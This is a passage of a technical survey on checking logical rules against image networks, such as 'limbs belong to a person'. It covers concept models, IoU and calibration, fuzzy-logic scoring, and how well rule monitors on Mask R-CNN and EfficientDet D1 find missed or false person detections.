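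Work from 2026 questions whether concepts lie along straight lines. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studies concepts with ordered levels, such as small to large, in models that generate images from text. It measures how far the intermediate levels depart from a line drawn from the lowest level to the highest, on a scale from 0 (along the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. These models were not image classifiers, so the scores may not carry over to the CNNs discussed here. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, allows a concept to be a flat subspace of several dimensions or a curved surface.

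Linear models are still common. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) represents each concept with one vector, and *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) defends linearity as a "first-order approximation". A linear approximation seems reasonable for rule checking, as long as someone measures its accuracy for each concept in the rule.

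### Choosing the layer and the labels

Early layers of a CNN have high-resolution maps, but each cell depends on a patch of the image too small to show a whole limb, while late layers combine information from wider areas but have coarse maps. Mikriukov and colleagues saw both effects, with grainy masks in early CNN layers and a drop in quality in the last layers of the classifiers. The best layer also varies by concept. Schwalbe and colleagues read "eye" from the third of the Mask R-CNN layers they considered and "wrist" from the fourth.

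Labels for body parts are laborious to draw, so the researchers built theirs from existing MS COCO annotations, which mark joints and eyes as single points. They drew a filled circle around each eye, wrist and ankle, and joined shoulder, elbow and wrist with thick lines to make an arm. The width of the circles and lines was 5% of the person's height. The resulting masks show roughly where a limb is but do not follow its outline.

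They also trained and tested each concept model only on images that contain the concept, so their results don't measure how often a model detects a concept that isn't there in images without it. This matters because a rule check runs on every image, including empty streets, where anything the arm model detects is a mistake.

Dankworth and colleagues encountered another drawback of real photographs when working with traffic signs. The only octagonal sign is also the only one that says "STOP", so a concept model trained on real signs could learn the lettering and still appear to detect octagons. They therefore generated 7,227 images in which shape, colour and symbol vary independently, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. They added some real data to reduce the difference between the generated images and photographs.

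For each concept, they trained five linear classifiers and averaged the weights. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Across their four CNNs, the average F1 scores were at least 0.98 for colours and shapes, and between 0.45 and 0.65 for symbols. The networks may represent symbols less clearly, but the lower scores could also be due to limited data, since some symbols appeared only about 15 times.

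A concept model also works only with the network weights it was trained on. When Dankworth and colleagues retrained one of the CNNs, VGG-16, on adversarial images and kept the old concept models, the F1 score for the "STOP" lettering fell from 0.904 to 0.011. Anyone who updates a network has to train and test its concept models again.

### Measuring overlap

F1 works for yes-or-no answers about an image. For masks, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

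IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

The score compares the labelled mask with the predicted one and ranges from 0 for masks that do not overlap to 1 for identical masks. Schwalbe and colleagues add up the pixels over all test images before dividing, so people who appear larger in an image count for more. They report the score at a threshold of 0.5 and at the best threshold, which they chose on separate validation images.

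| Concept | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | Mask R-CNN, 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, best threshold | EfficientDet D1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.340 | 0.296 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.305 | 0.242 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.246 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.069 |

These scores are low. By comparison, the detectors' own person boxes, converted to masks, reach 0.810 for Mask R-CNN and 0.684 for EfficientDet D1. If the wrist model for Mask R-CNN marks as many pixels as the labels do, an overlap of 0.184 means only about 31% of the marked pixels are correct. The same calculation gives 61% for "eye". The scores for small parts also depend heavily on the threshold. For EfficientDet D1, a well-chosen threshold more than doubles the overlap for "wrist" and "ankle".

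Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, IoU, which drops sharply with small position errors when the object is small. A person 200 pixels tall gets a wrist circle 10 pixels across. If the model predicts a circle of the right size but 5 pixels to one side, the IoU is only 0.24. Coarse maps make errors of this size likely. The local embeddings of Mikriukov and colleagues, each trained and scored on the same single image, averaged an IoU of only 0.55 to 0.70 in the three CNNs, even for whole objects such as cars and cats.

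### Loss and calibration

The loss is the quantity that training minimises. Binary cross-entropy, the standard choice, penalises each pixel more when the model gave the correct answer less probability. Because an arm covers few pixels, some researchers give "arm" pixels extra weight, which is called balanced cross-entropy. Dice loss directly rewards overlap between the predicted and true masks.

Balancing has a cost if we want to read the outputs as probabilities. Suppose 1% of pixels show an arm, and training weights those pixels by 0.99 and the others by 0.01. Consider a kind of pixel that turns out to be an arm 10% of the time. The output that minimises the weighted loss is

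0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

so the model reports 92% confidence where it should report 10%.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of positives. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. For small concepts, the expected error can be misleadingly low because the vast majority of pixels are easy background. With Dice loss on Mask R-CNN, the expected error was only 0.010, but the maximum error was 0.621.

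Schwalbe and colleagues compared the three losses and then applied Laplace calibration to each. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. The Laplace method instead approximates the range of plausible weights with a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values. The width of this distribution depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Averaging over the distribution pulls uncertain predictions towards 0.5. This can take a lot of computation for a large network, but it takes little for a concept model with a few hundred weights.

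| Loss (Mask R-CNN, average of five concepts) | Maximum calibration error | After Laplace | IoU, best threshold | IoU at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.297 | 0.239 |
| Dice | 0.621 | 0.451 | 0.265 | 0.263 |
| Balanced cross-entropy | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.115 | 0.047 |

All the overlaps are from before calibration, and those for cross-entropy are averages of the Mask R-CNN columns in the previous table. Plain cross-entropy is clearly the best calibrated. It also has the highest overlap with a tuned threshold, though Dice does slightly better at a threshold of 0.5. Laplace calibration helps the badly calibrated models most. For cross-entropy it lowers the maximum error by only 0.006, while the error varies between concepts by about 0.08, and the paper calls the advantage minor. The choice of loss clearly mattered more than calibrating afterwards.

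### What low overlap means for a rule

How often the rule check is wrong depends on which pixels the concept model gets wrong and how the rule uses them, so an overlap of 0.184 does not mean that the check is wrong 82% of the time.

Some of the concept model's errors are harmless when checking the rule "if there is a body part here, a person is here". If the wrist mask spills onto the forearm, the IoU falls, but the extra pixels are still inside the person and the rule gives the right answer. Confusing a wrist with an arm is also harmless, because IsBodyPart is true if any of the five parts is present. The harmful errors are marking wrists on trees, which causes false alarms, and missing the limbs of undetected pedestrians, which leaves the rule vacuously true. IoU combines all of these errors into one score. A better measure for this rule would be how often the concept model finds at least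 part of a visible limb, and how often it marks one where there is no person.

A rule's logical form also affects how errors in the concept models accumulate. If five concepts are joined by "or" and each concept model wrongly fires on 2% of images, independently of the others, at least one wrongly fires on almost 10%. Joining concepts by "and" accumulates misses instead. If "red", "octagonal" and "STOP" each have a 90% chance of being detected on a real stop sign, again independently, all three are detected only 73% of the time. On the remaining signs, a rule that begins "if red and octagonal and STOP" holds whatever the network predicts. Dankworth and colleagues also use the reverse rule, from "stop sign" to the three concepts, where a miss makes the network appear to break the rule on a sign it classified correctly.

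Rules that depend on exact positions, such as "the wrist is at the end of the arm", would be affected most. Given the overlaps in the table, I would not expect a breach of such a rule to be informative.

The cause of a low score is also hard to identify. The possible causes Schwalbe and colleagues list are poor training of the concept model, biased examples, and a network that does not represent the concept well enough. Only the last would be a finding about the network, since the other two are defects in the check. Trying other layers and better labels can help distinguish these causes. Mask R-CNN scored higher than EfficientDet D1 on all five body parts with the same labels and training method, which suggests that the networks account for some of the difference.

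### Concepts without labels, and rules from filters

The concept models described so far are all supervised, so someone had to choose each concept and label examples of it. Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in the activations, which people then interpret. Some of these methods cluster similar activations. Sparse autoencoders, which Sawant and Krejčí review, are small networks that learn a large collection of patterns and express each activation as a combination of a few of them.

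These methods need no labels and can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, such as a watermark the network relies on. They are less useful for checking an existing rule, because the patterns they find may not match its terms. An engineer who needs IsArm may find one pattern for sleeves and another for bent elbows, but none for arms. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* also raises concerns about the stability of sparse autoencoders, which matters because the terms in a rule must keep the same meaning. A third option is to take concepts from a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with text.

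Rule extraction derives rules from the network instead of testing the network against rules that people wrote. *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) builds on a method called ERIC. For each filter in the last convolutional layer, ERIC adds up the absolute values in the activation map. The filter counts as true if this total is above the filter's average total over the training images, and false otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from these true and false values, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

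On a network that classifies faces as male or female, one of the rules was

¬QE ∧ ¬DD ∧ LC → female

QE, DD and LC are arbitrary names for filters. To find out what a filter responds to, Ngan and colleagues averaged its activation maps over ten images that activated it strongly and looked at where the bright regions fell. This works only because every face in the data looks straight at the camera, so eyes and mouths are always in about the same place.

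The rules agreed with the network on 91.1% of images, a figure known as fidelity. They labelled 87.3% of images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the network. Because the rules only approximate the network, a property proved for the rules may not hold for the network. The network was also trained with a special method that encourages filters to specialise, so the result may be worse for an ordinary CNN.

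NeSyFOLD, a later system, also turns filters into true-or-false values but learns the rules with a different algorithm. Both systems can expose a strange rule that an engineer would never have thought to test. For checking a required rule, they share a weakness with Network Dissection, because each term is a single filter and its name is someone's interpretation. If an extracted rule seems to contradict "limbs belong to a person", the filter labelled "limb" may have the wrong label. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* avoids this problem by training supervised concept models before learning rules over their outputs, so the terms already have a meaning and a measurable error rate.

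## Scoring a rule with fuzzy logic

A concept model for "arm" gives a number between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and the person detector attaches a similar number to each box it draws. The connectives of ordinary logic accept only 0 and 1. An engineer can therefore round the numbers first, or use fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" to the values in between. Schwalbe and colleagues tried both on the rule about heads and limbs:

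F(p) = IsBodyPart(p) → ∃q (IsPerson(q) ∧ CloseBy(p, q))

For a given image, F(p) is the degree to which the rule holds at pixel position p.

### From boxes and masks to one number per pixel

The calculation has five steps.

1. Turn the person boxes into a mask. Every pixel inside a box gets the box's confidence score, and every pixel outside all boxes gets 0. Where boxes overlap, combine their scores with "or".
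2. Bring the concept masks to the same size. One can enlarge the coarse masks by interpolation, or shrink everything to the coarsest grid and keep the largest value in each cell.
3. Combine the masks for the five body parts with "or". The result is IsBodyPart(p).
4. Look for a person pixel near p. CloseBy can be a yes-or-no test for whether q lies in a small square around p, or it can fade with the distance d as exp(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 6 pixels, a person pixel 4 pixels away is close to degree 0.80.
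5. Apply the implication.

These are standard array operations, so the check adds little to the network's running time. The fading version of CloseBy uses a lot of memory, however, and in their main experiments Schwalbe and colleagues counted only p itself as close to p. This simplifies the rule to IsBodyPart(p) → IsPerson(p). Below, a is the truth value of the left side and b is the truth value of the right.

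The first step is lenient because a box also contains background. If the arm model detects an arm in a patch of wall between a pedestrian's legs, the patch still counts as "person" and the rule holds.

### Three sets of connectives

Fuzzy logic is a family of logics that differ in how they compute "and". The function for "and", called a t-norm, must give the same result in any order or grouping, must never fall when an input rises, and must leave a value unchanged when combining it with 1. Many functions qualify, but three are basic because every other continuous t-norm can be built from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains.

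| Logic | a and b | a or b | Strong implication: (not a) or b | Residuated implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | same as the strong one |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 − a + a × b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |

"Not a" is 1 − a throughout. Logicians usually give Gödel and product logic a negation that turns every value above 0 into 0, but that would discard most of a network's confidence information. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, every entry agrees with Boolean logic.

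Take a pixel where the body-part value is 0.8 and the person value is 0.1. The strong implication gives

- Łukasiewicz: 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3
- Gödel: max(0.2, 0.1) = 0.2
- product: 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Boolean logic with a threshold of 0.5 first rounds the inputs to "body part" and "no person", so the rule is simply false, with value 0. All four versions point to a breach here. They disagree more on borderline pixels:

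| Body part, person | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product | Boolean at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |

The Łukasiewicz version gives a score of 1 when the person value is at least as high as the body-part value, and otherwise subtracts the difference from 1. *NASP-T* (2025), which describes a classifier for aviation safety reports, uses it to penalise a model that is more confident of "engine failure" than of the "emergency landing" expected to follow. The Gödel version depends on only one of its two inputs at a time, while the product version responds to both. In the first row, for example, raising the person value from 0.1 to 0.19 would not change the Gödel score.

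The choice of logic also affects step 3. If all five concept models give a weak score of 0.2 at some pixel, IsBodyPart is 0.2 in Gödel logic, 0.67 in product logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. Because Łukasiewicz logic adds the scores, several weak detections can cause a false alarm on an object such as a bush.

Researchers have not agreed on which fuzzy logic is best. Dankworth and colleagues used Gödel logic for traffic signs and product logic for a language model that looks for bugs in code. In training, researchers want a connective to rise smoothly when either input rises, so that both inputs receive a correction. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that fuzzy logics were not designed for this. This shortcoming matters less when we only want to score a fixed network, but it matters again when an attacker follows the score's gradient.

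### Why the residuated implication misfires

Logicians generally prefer the last column of the first table. They start from the t-norm and define a → b as the largest value z for which "a and z" does not exceed b. As Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) show in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, the implication is then fully true exactly when b is at least as high as a. Combining a with a → b never gives a value higher than b, so a chain of inferences cannot overstate its conclusion. The strong implication lacks this guarantee. In the worked example with product logic, "body part" at 0.8 and the rule at 0.28 combine to 0.224, although "person" is only 0.1.

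A rule check doesn't chain inferences, so it gains little from the guarantee, and residuated implications can give very low scores on background pixels. Suppose a pixel of sky has a body-part value of 0.02 and a person value of 0.001. Both values indicate near certainty that nothing is there. The residuated product implication gives 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, almost a complete breach, and the Gödel version gives 0.001. The strong product implication gives 1 − 0.02 + 0.00002, or about 0.98. If we swap the two inputs, both residuated versions rise to 1.

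The product version goes wrong because it uses the ratio of the two numbers, and a ratio of two near-zero confidences is mostly noise. Schwalbe and colleagues tried setting concept values below 0.005 to zero, which would leave this pixel unchanged, and still got many false alarms. They settled on the strong implication. Łukasiewicz logic doesn't require this choice because its two implications are the same.

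### From pixels to images and test sets

An image obeys the rule if F(p) holds for every pixel p. In fuzzy logic, "for every" is normally scored as the lowest value of F(p) among the pixels, and "there is" as the highest. Another way to score "for every" is to combine the values for all pixels with the chosen logic's "and", which in Gödel logic also gives the lowest value.

Images have so many pixels that these readings are very strict. Suppose F is 0.99 at each of 1,000 pixels. The minimum is 0.99, but the product is about 0.00004 and the Łukasiewicz version is exactly 0. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) shows that the Łukasiewicz version rises above 0 only if the average over n pixels exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.999 here. The minimum has a different weakness, since one noisy pixel determines the score of the whole image.

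Schwalbe and colleagues therefore use the mean for "for every". A mean tolerates exceptions, which suits a rule that is only usually true. But it also rewards irrelevant pixels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pixels show a limb, and the rule fails completely on all 10. There are two ways to write the claim:

- For every limb pixel, there is a person. The mean over the 10 relevant pixels is 0.
- For every pixel, if it shows a limb, there is a person. The other 990 pixels satisfy the implication because they show no limb, so the mean is 990/1,000 = 0.99.

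In Boolean logic the two sentences are equivalent. When scores are averaged, though, even a total failure barely lowers the second sentence's score. Schwalbe and colleagues recommend the first form where it is applicable. That form requires choosing the relevant pixels by thresholding the concept models' uncertain output, and its score is undefined for an image with no limbs.

Their own image score averages the implication over every pixel, which helps explain why all their reported test-set scores exceed 0.97. The score can still rank two detectors on the same images, but its absolute value is not very informative, because adding empty sky to the pictures would raise it. When they looked for the worst images by hand, they left out pixels where the violation of the rule was 0.001 or less.

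Van Krieken and colleagues analyse a compromise for use in training:

1 − (average of (1 − F(p))^k)^(1/k)

With k = 1 this is the mean. A larger k gives more weight to the worst pixels, and as k grows the result approaches the minimum. In the example with 10 failures among 1,000 pixels, k = 2 gives 1 − √0.01 = 0.9.

"There is" needs a different treatment from "for every". If "for every" is a mean and we define "there is an x with G" in the usual way, as "not every x fails G", it also becomes a mean, and the two quantifiers give the same score. Schwalbe and colleagues apply the reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", to each predicted box. If an eye fills 10 of a box's 1,000 pixels, the mean gives "there is a body part in the box" a score of 0.01, while the maximum gives it a score of 1.

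They also chose the maximum because it gives the lowest value of any fuzzy version of "or". Suppose the rule accepts any of 25 neighbouring pixels as evidence of a person, and each has a person value of 0.04. The maximum is 0.04, the product version gives 0.64 and the Łukasiewicz version gives 1. Either of the last two could keep a real violation from being flagged.

The **aggregated consistency score** of a network applies "for every" again, over the images of a test set. When "for every" is computed as a mean throughout, the score is the average of the image scores. Dankworth and colleagues use a coarser measure, rule compliance, which is the fraction of rules satisfied across all images and rules.

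### The rule monitor

A consistency score describes a network in general. In use, the engineer wants to know where the current image breaks the rule. The **rule monitor** is the negation of the rule at each pixel:

M(p) = 1 − F(p)

The monitor raises an alarm at pixel p when M(p) reaches a threshold t. In product logic, M(p) = a × (1 − b), where a is the body-part value and 1 − b is the "no person" value. This gives 0.72 for the pixel in the worked example. The same threshold can give different results in different logics. For the borderline pixel, with a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, M is 0.10 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.30 in product logic and 0.55 in Gödel logic, so with t = 0.5 only the Gödel monitor raises an alarm.

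The highest M(p) in an image can serve as an alarm value for the whole image. When the image's consistency score is a mean, the alarm value is not its complement. For example, the image with 10 failing pixels has a consistency score of 0.99 and an alarm value of 1.

A single noisy pixel can again determine the maximum. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore average M over each window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head in their test images, and take the highest average. An isolated false-positive pixel then adds less than 0.001 to a window's average. Averaging also lowers the values for small body parts. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels at 0.72, with nothing around it, averages only 0.07. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that the window does not account for object size. It would smooth away evidence such as a distant pedestrian's wrist.

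### Why the confidences need calibration

Schwalbe and colleagues argue that treating a confidence as a truth value assumes that a higher value always means "more true", and that bad calibration violates this assumption. Because the rule compares the outputs of two separately trained models, a body-part value of 0.6 must also mean about the same thing as a person value of 0.6, which a correct ranking within each model does not guarantee.

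In the earlier example of balanced training, the concept model output 0.92 for a kind of pixel that was an arm only 10% of the time. If the person value is 0.1, the rule scores 0.17 in product logic with the inflated arm value and 0.91 with the correct one. Miscalibration alone therefore makes a satisfied rule look seriously violated.

Besides the Laplace method, engineers can use post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities with a function learned on held-out data (*CalArena*, 2026). *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that this drastically reduced calibration error for every detector and data set tested. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, beat Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. For masks, fitting the correction on a small data set can make the mask itself worse unless the method preserves the model's decisions,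 according to *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026).

A calibration correction may stop working when conditions change, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the resulting errors can differ by class, object size and image region. Calibration also doesn't set the alarm threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cautions that well-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a given rate of missed fires, and the same holds for missed pedestrians.

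The third problem concerns the person mask. A detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, and a missed person has no box. Step 1 assigns 0 outside the boxes by convention, so recalibrating the box scores cannot correct that value. This matters because the rule is meant to find missed people.

### Why a truth value is not a probability

Fuzzy logic was designed for vague statements. "Petr is tall" can be true to degree 0.7 even when everyone knows Petr's exact height. But a confidence of 0.7 for "arm" expresses uncertainty about a question that usually has a yes-or-no answer. Schwalbe and colleagues still use such confidences as truth values in fuzzy logic.

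Truth degrees and probabilities also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, the truth degrees of a statement's parts determine the truth degree of the whole. Cintula and colleagues observe that probabilities do not work this way, since the chance of both sunshine at noon and rain at midnight also depends on how the two events are related.

For the worked pixel, 0.8 can be read as the probability of a body part and 0.1 as the probability of a person. The rule fails if there is a body part and no person. These two events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the probability that both occur is between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on how much they overlap. The probability that the rule holds is therefore between 0.2, which is the Gödel score, and 0.3, which is the Łukasiewicz score. The product score of 0.28 is correct if the two events are independent.

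Arms and people are not independent. If every arm belongs to a person, "person" must be at least as probable as "arm", so a single consistent observer could not assign 0.8 to "arm" and 0.1 to "person". The score measures how strongly two models disagree, not the probability that an arm in the scene does not belong to a person or that the detector has missed somebody.

For longer formulas, even the limits fail. "If arm, then arm" is certain, but at a = 0.5 the strong implication gives 0.5 in Gödel logic and 0.75 in product logic, because the calculation doesn't account for both sides being the same event.

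Neighbouring pixels raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street photograph. They multiplied the pixel probabilities for "road" to estimate the chance that a region contains only road. If each pixel has a probability of 0.999, the product for a region of 1,000 pixels is 0.37. This calculation treats the pixels as independent, but they tend to be right or wrong together. For regions of this size, one CNN had an expected calibration error of 0.22, and its estimates were consistently too low. Recalibrating the networks did not solve the problem. A product over pixels should therefore not be read as the probability that an image obeys the rule.

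### Probabilistic and Boolean scoring

For some decisions, a real probability would be more useful than a truth value. A car could weigh a 5% chance of a missed pedestrian against the downsides of braking, but it couldn't use "the rule holds to degree 0.28" in this way. Calculating a real probability requires a model of how the events depend on each other. Riedlinger and colleagues built one by training a new detector that treats object centres as randomly scattered points with a learned density λ. The probability that a region contains no centre is then exp(−Λ), where Λ is the total density over the region. The detector's calibration error for regions of 1,000 pixels was 0.003, though this was for the probability of "no object centre", which is slightly different from "only road". Because this approach replaces the detector, it cannot check one that is already in use.

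It takes less work to keep the detector and use labelled images to count how often pixels with a given pair of values belong to a missed person. These counts convert a score into a probability, but only for conditions like those in the labelled images.

Boolean scoring spares the engineer from choosing among fuzzy logics, takes less memory, and produces a verdict anyone can inspect, such as that there is an arm mask but no person box. It also matches how other software often uses a detector, accepting boxes above a cutoff and discarding the rest. However, it loses information. A pixel with values 0.55 and 0.45 counts as the same breach as one with 1 and 0, while a pixel with 0.49 and 0 counts as no breach. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, raise a similar objection to yes-or-no verdicts, which can be opposite for two networks that behave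 almost identically.

Fuzzy scoring keeps the degrees of truth and works on a network without modifying it, which makes it well suited to ranking images for human review. It also depends less on a well-chosen threshold, as Schwalbe and colleagues found on both detectors. Boolean scoring is the more natural choice for counting visible limbs that lack a person box.

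## What rule checks found in object detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues ran their checks on the 2017 validation images of MS COCO, using two detectors with published weights trained on a separate part of the same dataset. The rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person" should expose people the detector missed, and "A person should have a body part" should expose person boxes drawn where there is nobody. MS COCO includes labelled boxes for the people in its images, so the researchers could measure how often a rule violation coincided with a real detection error.

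### Comparing the two detectors

On the first rule, Mask R-CNN had a global consistency score between 0.991 and 0.994, depending on the fuzzy logic and on calibration. EfficientDet D1 scored between 0.975 and 0.988. Since background pixels inflate these averages, the distance from 1 is more informative. With the same settings, EfficientDet's distance was 2 to 2.8 times Mask R-CNN's. Schwalbe and colleagues also varied the implication, the scaling of the masks and the definition of CloseBy, and EfficientDet did worse every time.

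Mask R-CNN is about three times as large as EfficientDet and finds people more accurately, so the ranking is plausible. But two detectors are too few to show that consistency correlates with accuracy. Some of the gap may also come from EfficientDet's weaker concept models.

### Finding missed people

For the monitor, a pixel counted as an error if it was inside a labelled person box but not inside any predicted box with a confidence above 0.5. An image counted as faulty if such pixels filled at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window. An image can therefore be faulty because the detector missed a person or because it drew too small a box around a person it found.

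The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen faulty image a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen fault-free one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The pixel-level AUC compares pixels in the same way. The F1 scores are for image-level alarms.

| Scoring | Mask R-CNN: pixel AUC | Image AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet D1: pixel AUC | Image AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 |
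|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.829 | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.840 | 0.671 | 0.421 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.833 | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.843 | 0.690 | 0.557 |
| Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.833 | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.847 | 0.695 | 0.592 |
| Product | 0.833 | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.843 | 0.689 | 0.500 |
| Product, calibrated | 0.834 | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.847 | 0.696 | 0.523 |

The monitor is much better at ranking pixels than images. One likely reason is that most pixels are easy background, where it correctly raises no alarm. An image's alarm value depends on its worst window, so one falsely detected limb anywhere in the image is enough to raise it.

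Fuzzy logic adds at most 0.02 to the AUC, and calibration at most 0.007. Fuzzy logic raises F1 more at a threshold of 0.5, but only because that threshold is poor for every version. When each version uses its best threshold, F1 ranges from 0.455 to 0.466 for Mask R-CNN and from 0.749 to 0.755 for EfficientDet. Fuzzy scoring is therefore most useful to an engineer who has no labelled images for tuning the threshold.

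### Comparison with an alarm that always fires

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. Some of their evidence consists of F-scores, which combine precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of faulty images that raise an alarm:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, F10 strongly favours recall, and F0.1 strongly favours precision. The best F10 scores look excellent, at 0.975 for Mask R-CNN and 0.993 for EfficientDet.

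The paper does not compare these scores with those of an alarm that fires on every image, but its figures allow the calculation. Such an alarm has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of faulty images, π. The formula becomes

Fβ = (1 + β²) × π / (β² × π + 1)

The paper reports that 27.7% of the test images are faulty. With π = 0.277, F10 is 101 × 0.277 / 28.7 = 0.975, the same as the monitor's score for Mask R-CNN.

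The 27.7% share of faulty images cannot also apply to EfficientDet. The paper reports that EfficientDet's monitor can reach a recall of 0.98 with a precision of 0.60. If 27.7% of images were faulty, the monitor would be flagging only 25% of the fault-free ones. Its AUC would then have to be at least 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735, but the highest reported AUC is 0.696. If EfficientDet's best F10 score, 0.993, again comes from flagging nearly every image, about 58% of images are faulty for this detector.

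| | F1 | F10 | F0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, best monitor | 0.466 | 0.975 | 0.492 |
| Mask R-CNN, always alarming | 0.43 | 0.975 | 0.28 |
| EfficientDet D1, best monitor | 0.755 | 0.993 | 0.899 |
| EfficientDet D1, always alarming (estimate) | 0.74 | 0.993 | 0.59 |

The comparison favors the monitor, because each of its scores uses the threshold that worked best on the test images. At the default threshold of 0.5, every version of the monitor has a lower F1 than the constant alarm.

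At its high-recall setting, the monitor for EfficientDet has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.60. This is barely better than flagging every image, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.58. A monitor tuned this way would catch nearly all the faulty images by flagging nearly all images.

The F0.1 scores show a real gain. EfficientDet's monitor can also reach a precision of 0.95 with a recall of 0.10. Out of 1,000 images, about 580 of them faulty, it would flag 61, and 58 of those would be faulty. Picking 61 images at random would give about 35 faulty ones. The gain is smaller for Mask R-CNN, where roughly half of the alarms are correct and 28% of all images are faulty. These settings suit an engineer choosing pictures to inspect, but a vehicle that relied on them would get no warning for most of the faulty images.

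Schwalbe and colleagues also say that fuzzy logic substantially improves the precision-weighted scores. Their results support this for Mask R-CNN, where F0.1 rises from 0.421 to as much as 0.492, but not for EfficientDet, where no fuzzy version beats the 0.899 reached with plain Boolean scoring.

### Boxes with no person in them

For the reverse rule, the monitor checks each predicted person box separately. A box counted as false if labelled people covered less than 20% of it. False boxes made up 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's.

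This monitor does better than an alarm on every box. Its best F10 is between 0.844 and 0.854 for Mask R-CNN, compared with 0.62 for the constant alarm, and between 0.452 and 0.480 for EfficientDet, compared with 0.03. Its AUC is about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet, the AUC is at least 0.985 with Boolean and product logic but 0.889 with Łukasiewicz logic. Only three in 10,000 EfficientDet boxes are false, so a few unusual cases could account for the gap between the logics.

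Even a good ranking produces many false alarms when errors are this rare. The best F1 for Mask R-CNN is 0.251, so at any threshold either about three quarters of the alarms are false or the monitor misses about three quarters of the false boxes. The monitor did worst on very small boxes, partly because its smoothing window has a fixed size.

### Inspecting the worst images

The researchers also manually inspected the images with the lowest consistency. Mask R-CNN tended to draw boxes that were too small when an object, or the person's own body, split the visible person into separate parts. It also seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for instance by the viewing angle or the edge of the picture.

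I find these observations more useful than the scores because a developer can learn from them what to look for. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest adding training images of people whose bodies are visually split by something in front of them. However, they do not report how many images they inspected or how often each pattern occurred. A breach also need not be a detection error. If the concept model identifies a puppet's arm as an arm and the detector correctly reports no person, the rule is still broken.

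Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules based on assumptions about anatomy may lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, the reverse rule could flag a correct detection of someone without visible limbs as suspicious.

### Contradictory labels in driving videos

Checking rules about a network's own outputs requires no concept models, which removes one source of error. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 such rules for ROAD, a collection of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Each bounding box has some of 41 labels, which identify the road user or traffic light and describe its actions and location.

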